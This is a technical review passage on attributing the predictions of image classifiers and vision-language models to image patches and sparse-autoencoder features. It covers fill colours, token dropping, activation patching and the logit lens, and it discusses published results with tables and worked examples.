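Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how these replacements affect image classifiers. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network can't accept a picture with a hole in it, so for ResNet-50 they painted the patches black. With half the patches gone, many of its predictions fell on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

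Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias and showed that it also makes explanations unreliable. They used LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. When they repeated it with eight fill colours, the top regions for one colour agreed with those for another barely more than random choices would. When they removed regions from the image, ResNet-50's prediction flipped about as quickly for random regions as for LIME's top regions, so this kind of deletion test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

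Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removed less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class of a photograph after blurring all of it. Training the network on pictures with half their patches blacked out removed much of the bias, but the explanations then apply to the retrained network, which may work differently from the original.

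Blank pictures aren't neutral for vision-language models either. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate how concrete a word is on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the answers with ratings by people. The question was about the word alone, so an uninformative picture should have made no difference. These are the root-mean-square errors for concrete words:

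| Model | No picture | White picture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| InternVL3 8B | 1.07 | 1.27 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Noise doubled the error for two of the five models. For abstract words, both the white picture and the noise made Gemma 3 more accurate, so they probably lowered its ratings in general. An ablation that replaces the whole picture with white or noise would measure this shift together with the loss of the picture's content.

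Jiang and colleagues also used a black picture as the baseline for integrated gradients, to explain Qwen2.5-VL's rating of the word "nature", which people rate at 2.92. Their baseline also replaced the question's words with padding, and they averaged the gradient at eight points. The image tokens' share of the total absolute attribution was 0.2% for a white picture, 4.5% for noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% for two photographs. The model answered 3 with the white picture and the noise, but 5 with either photograph. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied more on the image when it gave the worse answer.

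That reading is plausible, but the shares measure only differences from a black picture. A black picture would have received a share of exactly 0, even if adding it changed the answer. A white picture can also receive a share of almost 0 if the model treats white and black alike, but adding a white picture raised this model's error on concrete words. The method also attributed the logit of whichever token the model chose, which was "3" in two cases and "5" in the other two. Using the logit difference between "5" and "3" throughout would have made the four cases easier to compare.

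### Dropping a token or setting it to zero

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of tokens, so a researcher can leave some of them out. Jain and colleagues split the image into patches, added the position information, then dropped the tokens for the removed patches. A small vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, it usually moved to a related class. Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so explanations no longer depended on one.

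Part of this improvement came from the architecture. The transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues painted patches black for both models, and dropping the tokens reduced its bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still recommends dropping tokens over filling in pixels.

The method is harder to apply to a model like Gemma 3. The model's pooling step needs a complete grid, so it is simplest to drop a token after the encoder, but by then other tokens may already contain information from the same patch. An incomplete set of image tokens may also affect the language model's output.

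Dropping a token doesn't fit the linear estimate well, since there is no replacement value to subtract. Jain and colleagues ran into this with a method that learns a mask by gradient descent. The mask needs values between 0 and 1, while a token is either present or absent. One solution is to multiply the token's term in the softmax by a gate $g$ and take the gradient as $g$ falls from 1 to 0. If the head gives token $j$ the weight $A_j$, the token's value is $v_j$ and the head's output is $o$, then

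$$\text{true effect of dropping } j = \frac{A_j}{1-A_j}\,(v_j - o), \qquad \text{linear estimate} = A_j\,(v_j - o)$$

The estimate is the true effect multiplied by $1 - A_j$, so it is only 1% too small for a token with 1% of the attention but 60% too small for one with 60%.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose one attention head adds its output directly to the logit difference between "dog" and "cat". Its attention scores before the softmax are 1.1 for a muzzle token and 0 for an ear token and a background token, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The tokens' values are 5, 4 and 0, so the output is $0.6\times5 + 0.2\times4 = 3.8$.

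| What happens to the muzzle token | New output | True contribution | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zero vector replaces it | 1.33 | 2.47 | 3.79 |
| The researcher drops it | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| A cat's muzzle replaces it (same score, value −2) | −0.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The zero vector still has a score of 0, which gives it a third of the attention. Dropping the token instead moves all of its attention to the ear and the background. The linear estimate is exact for the cat's muzzle because the attention weights stay the same and only the value changes. All three true contributions are correct, each for a different way of removing the patch.

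Normalisation, which this example leaves out, can make the estimate for a zero vector much worse. Gradient times input gives the token no credit for anything the next attention layer reads from it, unless the backward pass holds the normalisation scale constant, as in RelP.

### Matched pictures that differ in one property

The closest equivalent to swapping "Mary" for "John" is a second picture that changes only what the researcher wants to study. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues built such pairs from existing datasets in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025). In one pair, the first photograph shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat instead. Other pairs change an object's state or the emotion on a face. The model must choose between two answers, such as "happy" and "angry".

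The researchers ran the model on the second picture, restored one activation from the first, and recorded how far the logit difference moved back towards the first answer. They did this for LLaVA 1.5, in which image and text tokens share one sequence, and for BLIP, in which text tokens attend to the image through separate cross-attention layers.

The choice of replacement picture changed which layers seemed important. When the researchers made the replacement by adding random noise, only the last MLP layers seemed to matter. When they used matched pairs, the early and middle layers did too. Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the matched-pair result more because it resembles what they found when they swapped words in the question, and because earlier studies of language models also point to the middle layers. This agreement is reasonable support, but nobody has independently established which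 layers matter.

Golovanevsky and colleagues restored activations at text positions, where using two different photographs causes little trouble. Patching single image tokens would be harder, because the puppy and the goat may be in different parts of their pictures, and swapping the tokens at one position could replace a muzzle with grass. The researchers also had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, repaint part of the original, for example to move a seated man from sand to a chair. This gave similar results to the dataset pairs and should keep the rest of the picture in place, but the generator sometimes adds errors, such as extra fingers on a hand.

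As with pairs of sentences, even a perfect pair of images gives credit only to the property that changes. In the puppy and goat pair, legs, fur and grass get no credit, although they may be why the model names an animal at all.

### Where a feature fires and which patches cause it

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied how the encoder's mixing of information between patches affects latent features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead treated the feature's activation as the output to explain and traced it back to the input patches. They call the method CaFE and the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

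The researchers trained an SAE on each layer of the CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder. One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The map traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature is active only when pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have labelled the feature "floor".

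They tested the maps with insertion curves, adding patches to a blank picture and tracking the feature's activation instead of a class probability. The activation returned much faster when they inserted patches in order of attribution than in order of activation. Of the attribution methods they compared, AttnLRP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, a sampling method. The test is weaker for features like "Despair", which need both pills and a face, because inserting the pills alone should have little effect until the face is there too.

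Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that were active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. These judgements, which Han and colleagues acknowledge are subjective, suggest that a map of where a feature is active is usually a fair guide to its cause, except for a significant minority of features in the late layers. Vision-language models generally take their image tokens from these layers.

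A high attribution score for a feature at one image token shows that the language model used information at that token, but identifying the pixels that information came from requires a second attribution, from the feature back to the image.

Attention weights don't solve the problem. In both BLIP and LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that a few uninformative patches received a very large share of the attention from the text. Some heads mainly moved attention away from these patches and spread it over the rest of the image.

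### Inserting a patch's activations into a blank picture

If the encoder spreads evidence between patches, removing the pixels of one patch may have little effect, and showing that patch alone may not give the model enough context to recognise anything. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, therefore insert what the network computed for a patch when it saw the whole picture. Their method, CAAP, works on vision transformers that classify images:

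1. Run the classifier on the photograph and on a plain white picture, and store the activations from both.
2. For one patch, take the photograph's activations at that patch and its eight neighbours, in the first two-thirds of the layers.
3. Insert them at the same positions in the run on the white picture.
4. Let the classification token read the combined activations, and record the probability of the class.

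The probability is the patch's score. Scoring every patch this way would normally take one run per patch, but Izadi and colleagues compute all the scores together by giving each patch its own copy of the classification token. Each copy can attend only to the photograph's activations at its own nine positions and to the white picture's activations everywhere else. The whole map therefore takes one ordinary run and one larger run, which is fast without a linear approximation.

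Measurements of attention guided the choice of layers. In the early layers, patches of an object attended increasingly to other patches of the same object, while in the later layers they attended increasingly to the background. Scores were most faithful when the inserted activations stopped at an intermediate layer. Of the four neighbourhoods tested, a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results.

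Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with other methods on ImageNet, using four large vision transformers. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, in percentage points, so higher is better. IxG+ combines gradient-times-input scores from several layers, Libra IxG+ adds a correction to the backward pass, and ViT-CX masks patch embeddings.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
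|---|---|---|---|---|
| IxG+ | −5.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 14.8 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP came first on three models and second on DeiT3, behind Libra IxG+. Most of its advantage came from deletion, even though CAAP is itself a kind of insertion. On CLIP, its deletion area was 34.4, compared with 44.3 for Libra IxG+, while their insertion areas were almost equal at 75.9 and 75.2.

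On three of the models, CAAP's highest-scoring point also fell on the labelled object more often than any other method's. On ViT-L/16 it did so in 73% of pictures, against 53% for the next best method. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

Using black, noise or the mean colour instead of white made little difference to the insertion and deletion results. Every patch is inserted into the same blank picture, so a bias that affects all the scores equally leaves their ranking unchanged. CAAP did better than two simpler methods that inserted or deleted the pixels of the same 3 by 3 block of patches.

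A high CAAP score shows that the network can read the class from the activations at a position, but not that the pixels there supplied the evidence, since those activations already contain information from the rest of the picture. Stopping at two-thirds of the layers limits this mixing but doesn't prevent it. Unlike ablation, CAAP would give a high score to both redundant patches in the earlier two-patch example.

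Izadi and colleagues leave text-generating models for future work. The shortcut with copied classification tokens would take more computation in these models, because the information can pass through every text position before it reaches the answer.

### Removing image tokens inside the language model

Painting over pixels changes everything the model computes from them. Ablating an image token at the encoder's output leaves intact any information the encoder has already copied to other image tokens. Ablating it at a later layer of the language model also leaves intact any information already copied to the text tokens. The same patch can therefore contribute a lot at one stage and almost nothing at another.

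In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested at which layer the image tokens stop mattering in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. They set all the image tokens to zero at one layer, had the model describe the picture, and had another language model rate the description's coherence. Zeroing the tokens in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 it had almost no effect. They conclude that the image information has moved to the text tokens by then. Adding a direction for a different object to the image tokens also changed the descriptions less in later layers.

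The coherence rating is a weak measure for this purpose, because a fluent description of the wrong object can be coherent. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, examined the answers themselves, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. They distinguish two routes by which image information reaches the last token, which produces the answer. On the direct route, it passes straight from the image tokens to the last token. On the text-mediated route, it passes first to the question tokens and then to the last token.

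They used pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. For drawings of coloured shapes, they changed only the shape or its position. For photographs, they either used a different object or flipped the picture from left to right. They ran the model on the first picture but replaced the activations of the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from the second. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens the other. This table shows how often the model followed the question's tokens:

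| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

The route therefore depends on the task and, for the third task, also on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered photograph the model may first have to find the object. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same pattern. Rewording the question didn't change the route, but listing the possible answers in the prompt made the model rely partly on the question's tokens when naming objects.

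When patching was done one layer at a time, replacing the image tokens changed answers about relative position only until the information had moved to the text tokens in the middle layers. When the task was to name objects, replacing them had an effect throughout the model. A low score for an image token in a late layer can therefore be correct for that layer even if the patch mattered to the answer.

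Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and inserted the question tokens' activations from a run on the original picture. The model still named the drawn shapes correctly every time and the photographed objects 82% of the time, or 92% with a black or white picture instead of noise. The question's tokens evidently contained the object's identity, although the model hadn't used it when it could get the identity from the image tokens. The model also lost almost no accuracy when the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the image. They conclude that the route through the text tokens is a fallback, so an ablation can show what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does.

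This may partly explain Rajaram and colleagues' result, because zeroing the image tokens also removes the competing signal. But a model that still answers correctly after losing the direct route may have lost much of its logit lead. Accuracy doesn't measure that loss, and Salazar and colleagues didn't report the logit difference.

Their results for LLaVA 1.5 are also harder to explain. Tests with matched pictures suggested that it names objects by the direct route, like the other models. But when the researchers stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy on drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without a picture. LLaVA 1.5 therefore seems to use the text-mediated route as more than a fallback.

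A gradient may fail to capture the fallback, as with the backup heads in GPT-2, and give an image token a high score even though removing the token barely changes the answer. A matched picture is therefore a fairer test of the gradient than a blank one if the goal is to find the patches the model normally uses.

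## Scoring image patches and features in vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

The logit lens is the simplest way to connect an image patch with a word, and it needs neither an ablation nor a gradient. It takes the residual-stream vector at one position, skips the remaining layers and multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix. At an image token, this gives a logit for every word in the vocabulary. The logits for "cat" at all the image tokens form a map of the picture, with high values where the vectors resemble that word. The map can outline the cat accurately even if those tokens had no effect on the answer. To estimate how much each image token affected the answer, researchers have combined the token's activations with a gradient.

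### Reading image tokens as words

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), a post written with Neel Nanda, applied the logit lens to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The model's output layer scores 1,000 image classes rather than words, and it normally takes only the classification token's vector as input. Joseph gave it each patch's vector instead. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this labelled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet", although the model had been trained only to predict one label for the whole picture. The method also made mistakes, such as labelling the centre of a green apple a bagel.

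The maps can outline an object because each layer only adds to the vector at an image token, so the vector keeps much of the content of its own patch. To measure how well this works in vision-language models, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, used the maps to segment the object that a phrase describes. They kept the image tokens above a threshold and compared the result with the object's true outline. They also fine-tuned the models with an extra loss that rewards a high probability for the object's name at tokens inside its bounding box and a low probability elsewhere. The scores are the area shared with the true outline as a percentage of the combined area, on the RefCOCO dataset:

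| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that the maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Their examples support this, but the original Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on average than the older LLaVA.

A good outline shows what a token encodes. To see why this differs from what the answer used, let $x_p$ be the vector at image token $p$, and let $u_t$ and $u_c$ be the rows of the output matrix for the target and comparison tokens. The logit lens and linear attribution then give

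$$\text{logit lens: } (u_t-u_c)\cdot x_p \qquad\qquad \text{linear attribution: } g_p\cdot x_p,\quad g_p=\nabla_{x_p}D$$

The logit lens compares every vector with the same fixed direction. The gradient $g_p$ depends on how the later layers read that particular token.

The difference is greatest after the last layer. The model computes the answer's logits at the last text position, and no later layer can carry information there from the image tokens. The gradient at every image token is therefore exactly zero, and removing any image token's vector at this point would not change the logits. Yet Joseph's map of the cat and the toilet comes from the last layer, as do the maps from Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's fine-tuned models. In models that read the picture before the question, the map for "cat" is also the same whether the question is about the cat or the toilet.

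The extra loss changed the models' answers. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 86.8% originally, 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.9% with the extra loss. The loss applies to the last layer, but training with it also changes the earlier layers, which the answer does depend on.

### One score for each patch and feature

The formula for the attribution of one SAE feature, from the work on text, also applies at image tokens. If $f_{p,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $p$ and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the estimated effect of setting the feature to zero at that token alone is

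$$\hat C_{p,i}=f_{p,i}\,\big(d_i\cdot g_p\big)$$

Each combination of token and feature has its own score. A feature can be equally active at two tokens but have very different scores, because the gradient differs between tokens.

The scores form a table of tokens by features, and nearly all its entries are zero (more than 99.8% in the dictionaries of Damianos and colleagues).

Here is a small table with invented numbers. The picture shows a dog with pointed ears on a fluffy blanket, and the scores are contributions to "dog" over "cat":

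| Image token | Snout feature | Fur feature | Pointed-ear feature | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Ear | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Blanket | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| **Feature score** | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The sum of each row is a patch's score, and the sum of each column is a feature's score over the whole image. Olah and colleagues had earlier scored the positions and channels of GoogLeNet in the same way.

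The ear's score of 0 is the correct estimate for removing the whole token, if the individual scores are right. But it results from two features that shift the odds in opposite directions, each by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. The fur feature also has a small total because it favours "dog" on the animal and "cat" on the blanket. Adding absolute values instead gives the ear a score of 1.6 and the fur feature 2.0, which puts fur ahead of the snout. These totals include the effects that cancelled in the signed sums, but they don't predict the result of any ablation or show which token a feature favours.

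Adding up the features also has a less obvious consequence. The sum for one patch is

$$\sum_i \hat C_{p,i}=g_p\cdot\sum_i f_{p,i}\,d_i=g_p\cdot(\hat x_p-b_{\text{dec}})$$

where $\hat x_p$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the vector and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder's bias. The individual features have dropped out. If the reconstruction were perfect and the bias zero, the patch score would simply be gradient times input for that token, which needs no SAE at all. Latent features can explain why a patch has its score, but they change the score only through the bias and whatever the reconstruction misses.

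### Ranking patches in Gemma 3 4B

Damianos and colleagues used a version of this score to find the image patches behind the words in captions. For each patch, they added the scores of all the features in all 34 layers:

$$S_p=\sum_{\ell}\sum_i f^{(\ell)}_{p,i}\,\Big(d^{(\ell)}_i\cdot\nabla_{h^{(\ell)}_p}z_t\Big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}_p$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ at patch $p$, and $z_t$ is the logit of the target token. Because the formula uses a single logit rather than a logit difference, a patch that makes every noun more likely gets credit for the target noun. Summing over layers also counts an influence more than once when a later MLP passes on the effect of an earlier one. The total can still be useful for ranking patches, but it doesn't estimate how far the logit would fall.

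They computed the scores with SAEs and with transcoders, then set the 1, 5 or 10 highest-ranked patches to zero and measured the probability of the word. The photographs came from the Flickr30K dataset, and the words were mainly nouns and adjectives. In the examples they present, the patches chosen with transcoders looked more relevant to the word than those chosen with SAEs, and removing them usually lowered its probability more.

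This comparison uses individual photographs, with no average over the dataset. It also compares the two methods only with each other, not with randomly chosen patches, so it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from losing any 10 of the 256 image tokens.

Damianos and colleagues attribute the advantage to transcoders capturing what a layer does, whereas SAEs only describe its state. The algebra above makes this doubtful. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same MLP output, and both scores use the same gradient, so once the features are summed, the two patch scores can differ only because of the decoder biases and reconstruction errors. These errors are small but can still have large attributions. Multiplying the gradient by the true MLP output would give a third ranking with no reconstruction error, which would show whether either dictionary ranks patches better than using no dictionary.

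Their control with unrelated photographs, described earlier, is also based on individual examples. It is a weak test of the ranking, because a random ranking would also pass if no patch mattered. The size of the scores would be more informative, since a good method should score every patch close to zero in that case.

The results on hallucination, by contrast, are averages from the 150 answers mentioned earlier, which GPT-5 had labelled as correct or hallucinated responses to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark. In the graphs of hallucinated answers, paths covered a shorter distance between tokens, averaging 64.5 positions against 69.6 for correct answers. The most active feature had a slightly larger share of the total activation, 5.3% against 5.0%.

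The classifier built on such statistics had an AUC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 60%. Balanced accuracy gives correct and hallucinated answers equal weight, so always guessing "hallucinated" would score 50%. The random classifier used for comparison had an AUC of 0.55 rather than the expected 0.5, which shows roughly how much noise there is in a sample this small. The distance between tokens may also partly reflect the length of the question or answer. These results don't test whether the patch scores are faithful.

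Naming the features in such a table is also difficult. Across 10,000 Flickr30K samples, Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for exactly one vocabulary token. About half were active for between 21 and 100 different tokens, and 45 were active for all 2,413. A feature that responds to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier" may still represent one concept, so these counts don't prove that the features are mixtures. But a name as specific as "snout" would hardly fit a feature that is active for every token.

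### Adjusting attention maps for chest X-rays

In a master's thesis at TU Wien, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) used the same row sums to correct an existing method, TransMM. TransMM resembles the method of Chefer and colleagues but multiplies the gradients by the attention weights instead of by their relevance. The models were image classifiers, so the target was the logit of a class, such as a diagnosis.

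Šula computes a score $s_p$ for each patch by adding activation times gradient over all SAE features. The next step subtracts the median score and divides by a measure of spread, so that a typical patch has a normalised score $\tilde s_p$ of 0. Each patch then gets a multiplier

$$w_p=c^{\tanh(\kappa\,\tilde s_p)}$$

where $\kappa$ controls the sensitivity and $c$ is the largest multiplier allowed. With $c=10$, a typical patch keeps a multiplier of 1, a patch with a very high score approaches 10 and one with a very low score approaches 0.1. The multipliers rescale the patches in TransMM's attention maps before it combines the layers.

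The thesis tests the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, with two vision transformers. These are the improvements over unmodified TransMM, as percentages of its own scores:

| Test | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the scores of random sets of patches and the effect of removing them | 9.7–43.0% |
| SaCo, which removes groups of patches separately and checks that higher-scoring groups matter more | 10.5–34.8% |
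| Pixel flipping, a deletion curve | 1.8–10.8% |

The improvement was statistically significant on all three tests for one dataset and on two of the three for each of the others. Results did not get worse on any test for any dataset. They are averages over real removals, so they are stronger evidence than examples of convincing maps.

According to Šula, neither the activations nor the gradients alone were enough to produce the improvement. Šula also argues that the SAE helps by separating relevant concepts from irrelevant ones within a patch. But the method adds the features back together before using them, so the sum again equals the gradient times the reconstruction. If the SAE itself helps, it must be because the reconstruction leaves out parts of the activation that would have made the score worse.

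### Tracing a whole-image feature to features of patches

Column sums keep the features separate. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used them to explain features of the classification token, which summarises the whole picture, in image encoders such as DINOv3. They explained the activation of one such feature instead of a logit difference. A complete explanation of a vision-language model's answer would need this kind of second attribution, from a feature back to the image.

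They trained one SAE on the classification token after the last layer and another on the patch tokens one layer earlier. To explain a feature $y$ of the classification token, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_p$ of $y$ at every patch token, and keep the smallest set of patches with at least 80% of the total gradient length.
2. Score each patch feature by adding absolute values over these patches: $\sigma_i=\sum_p\big|f_{p,i}\,(d_i\cdot g_p)\big|$.
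3. Keep the highest-scoring features and combine their directions, weighting each one by $d_i\cdot g_p$.
4. Move the patch tokens along the combined direction, and use a separately trained decoder to turn the result back into a picture.

Taking absolute values prevents a feature's opposite effects at different patches from cancelling out, as they would for the fur feature in the example. It can also give high scores to features that are influential but not specific. For one target, the top-ranked patch feature mainly indicated where the object was. Steering with only a few top-ranked features also changed many features other than the target.

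Gu and colleagues tested the combined direction on 128 features, with five bird photographs for each. They edited the patch tokens, decoded a picture, encoded that picture again and measured the target feature. For comparison, they steered along the plain gradient with the same total change. The plain gradient stopped working when the change exceeded about 1% of the overall size of the patch vectors, and the decoded pictures collapsed. The combined direction produced a steadily growing response up to about 20%. It also changed the target more selectively than the plain gradient once it included more than about 32 features.

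The target moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, and the correlation between the strength of the change and the response was 0.93. Steering single patch features directly gave only 64.4% and 0.71. Some of the failures may come from the decoder rather than the attribution, because the measurement goes through a generated picture. The steering test also shows only that the selected features can move the target, not that each one contributed the estimated amount to the original activation.

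The decoded pictures also help with naming features. The photographs that most activated one feature all showed birds with pale tails, so it could have been responding to the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white in the decoded picture, which showed that the feature responded to colour.

To measure this benefit, Gu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6 Terra several kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new pictures would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On bird photographs with DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing highly activating pictures, 73.0% after also seeing weakly activating ones and 74.8% after seeing the decoded changes as well. Adding the changes to both kinds of picture improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. Because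 the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time on the bird photographs, a feature with a correct attribution score can have a misleading label.

### Attention heads behind spatial features

Other researchers have attributed features to the attention heads that carry information from the image tokens to the text. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) studied features for spatial relations such as "above" and "in front of". It extends *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), in which largely the same team studied one model.

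They started with SAEs trained on a text-only language model and trained them further on the vision-language model built from it. They looked for features that had changed direction substantially, were active when the model processed pictures, and were active more often for questions about space. To exclude features that merely respond to words like "left", they replaced the questions with neutral ones and kept the features that stayed active. In LLaVA-MORE, a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced about a million features to 711.

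For a feature with direction $d_f$, Batra and colleagues defined the quantity to attribute as the projection of the residual stream onto that direction, added over the text tokens after the image:

$$m_f=\sum_{t}x_t\cdot d_f$$

The projection replaced the feature's activation because the projection has no threshold, so its gradient does not vanish when the feature is inactive. However, other features with similar directions also affect the projection.

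For the contrasting run, they replaced all the image tokens at the model's input with one average image token. They then applied attribution patching to each head's output, once with the gradient from the original run and once with the gradient from the contrasting run. They took absolute values at each text position and averaged the results over the 100 examples that activated the feature most. These are the top three heads for three features, written as layer and head:

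| Relation | Gradient from the original run | Gradient from the contrasting run | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of (layer 15) | 13.1, 12.12, 13.18 | 13.18, 5.17, 13.1 | 2 |
| At the back of (layer 20) | 12.12, 13.18, 13.1 | 13.1, 13.18, 14.31 | 2 |
| Above (layer 7) | 5.17, 6.5, 0.31 | 5.17, 2.5, 2.6 | 1 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so this much agreement is very unlikely to be chance. Head 13.1 also attended to the relevant objects when the question was about something being "on top of" something else, while the lowest-ranked heads did not. But both columns are linear estimates, and replacing every image token at once is a large change, so the columns could share errors. Batra and colleagues don't report patching the heads to check these estimates. Their attention maps are individual examples, which test whether the explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful.

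They did test whether the features affect the answers. They removed a feature's direction from the text positions in every layer, which is a stronger intervention than setting the feature to zero in one layer. They then measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations and on general questions about pictures:

| Model | Spatial questions, average change | General questions, largest change for any feature |
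|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | −10.1 points | −0.8 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | −12.3 points | −1.0 points |
| InternVL3.5 2B | −14.6 points | −1.5 points |

Removing random features in PaliGemma 2 changed spatial accuracy by only half a point on average. But the table lists the features with the largest effects, and Batra and colleagues tested each on the questions that activated it most, so the averages overstate the effect of a typical spatial feature.

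The method for selecting features also mattered. Removing features from PaliGemma 2 that were chosen only because they were more active on spatial questions lowered accuracy on general questions by about 26 points, so those features evidently did much more than represent space.

A further experiment on PaliGemma 2 suggests that only a small part of the spatial features' activation comes from the picture. Replacing the picture with plain grey lowered their activation by 8.3% on average, compared with 36.8% for features involved in reading text in images. That small part may still determine the answer. But a score for the whole feature would then combine the effect of the picture with a much larger effect of the question, and only the scores at individual image tokens could separate them.

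### The same task in pictures and in text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues investigated why vision-language models are usually better at a task when the information comes as text. They wrote an image version and a text version of five tasks. In the counting task, the model counts the bananas in either a picture or a list of words. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B.

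They scored every attention head and MLP neuron at each position with attribution patching on the logit difference, averaging the gradient at five points along the path between the original prompt and a random prompt for the same task with a different answer. They took the absolute value of each score, averaged over prompts, and kept just enough of the top-scoring components to preserve more than 80% of the logit difference on new prompts. This took 7% of the components on average for text and 15% for images. They measured the faithfulness of the whole set with a real intervention, replacing the values of all other components with those from the second prompt.

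As with the puppy and the goat, the objects in two random pictures may be in different places, so the scores at image tokens mix an object's identity with its position. The scores at the question's tokens don't have this problem, because the question has the same words in both prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared the two circuits for each task. They measured how many components were in both, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match. They also exchanged part of one circuit for the corresponding part of the other and measured faithfulness again:

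| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and picture circuits | After exchanging this part |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, or the text that replaces it | About 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Little loss |
| The last token | 38% | Little loss |

The models seem to process pictures and text differently but use the information in similar ways once it reaches the question. Two sets of components for processing the question overlapped by only 12% but worked almost equally well, so finding a set that preserves the answer doesn't show that it is the only such set or that the components outside it do nothing.

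The comparison at the image is less certain, because some of the loss may come from a change in method. A word in a list has no corresponding image token, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored positions there and treated each exchanged component as active at every image or text token.

They next examined what image tokens encode by comparing, in each layer, the vectors at those tokens with the vectors at the tokens of the equivalent text. The two became more similar in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of the information to later positions. The content that a logit lens can read most easily may therefore appear too late to influence the answer.

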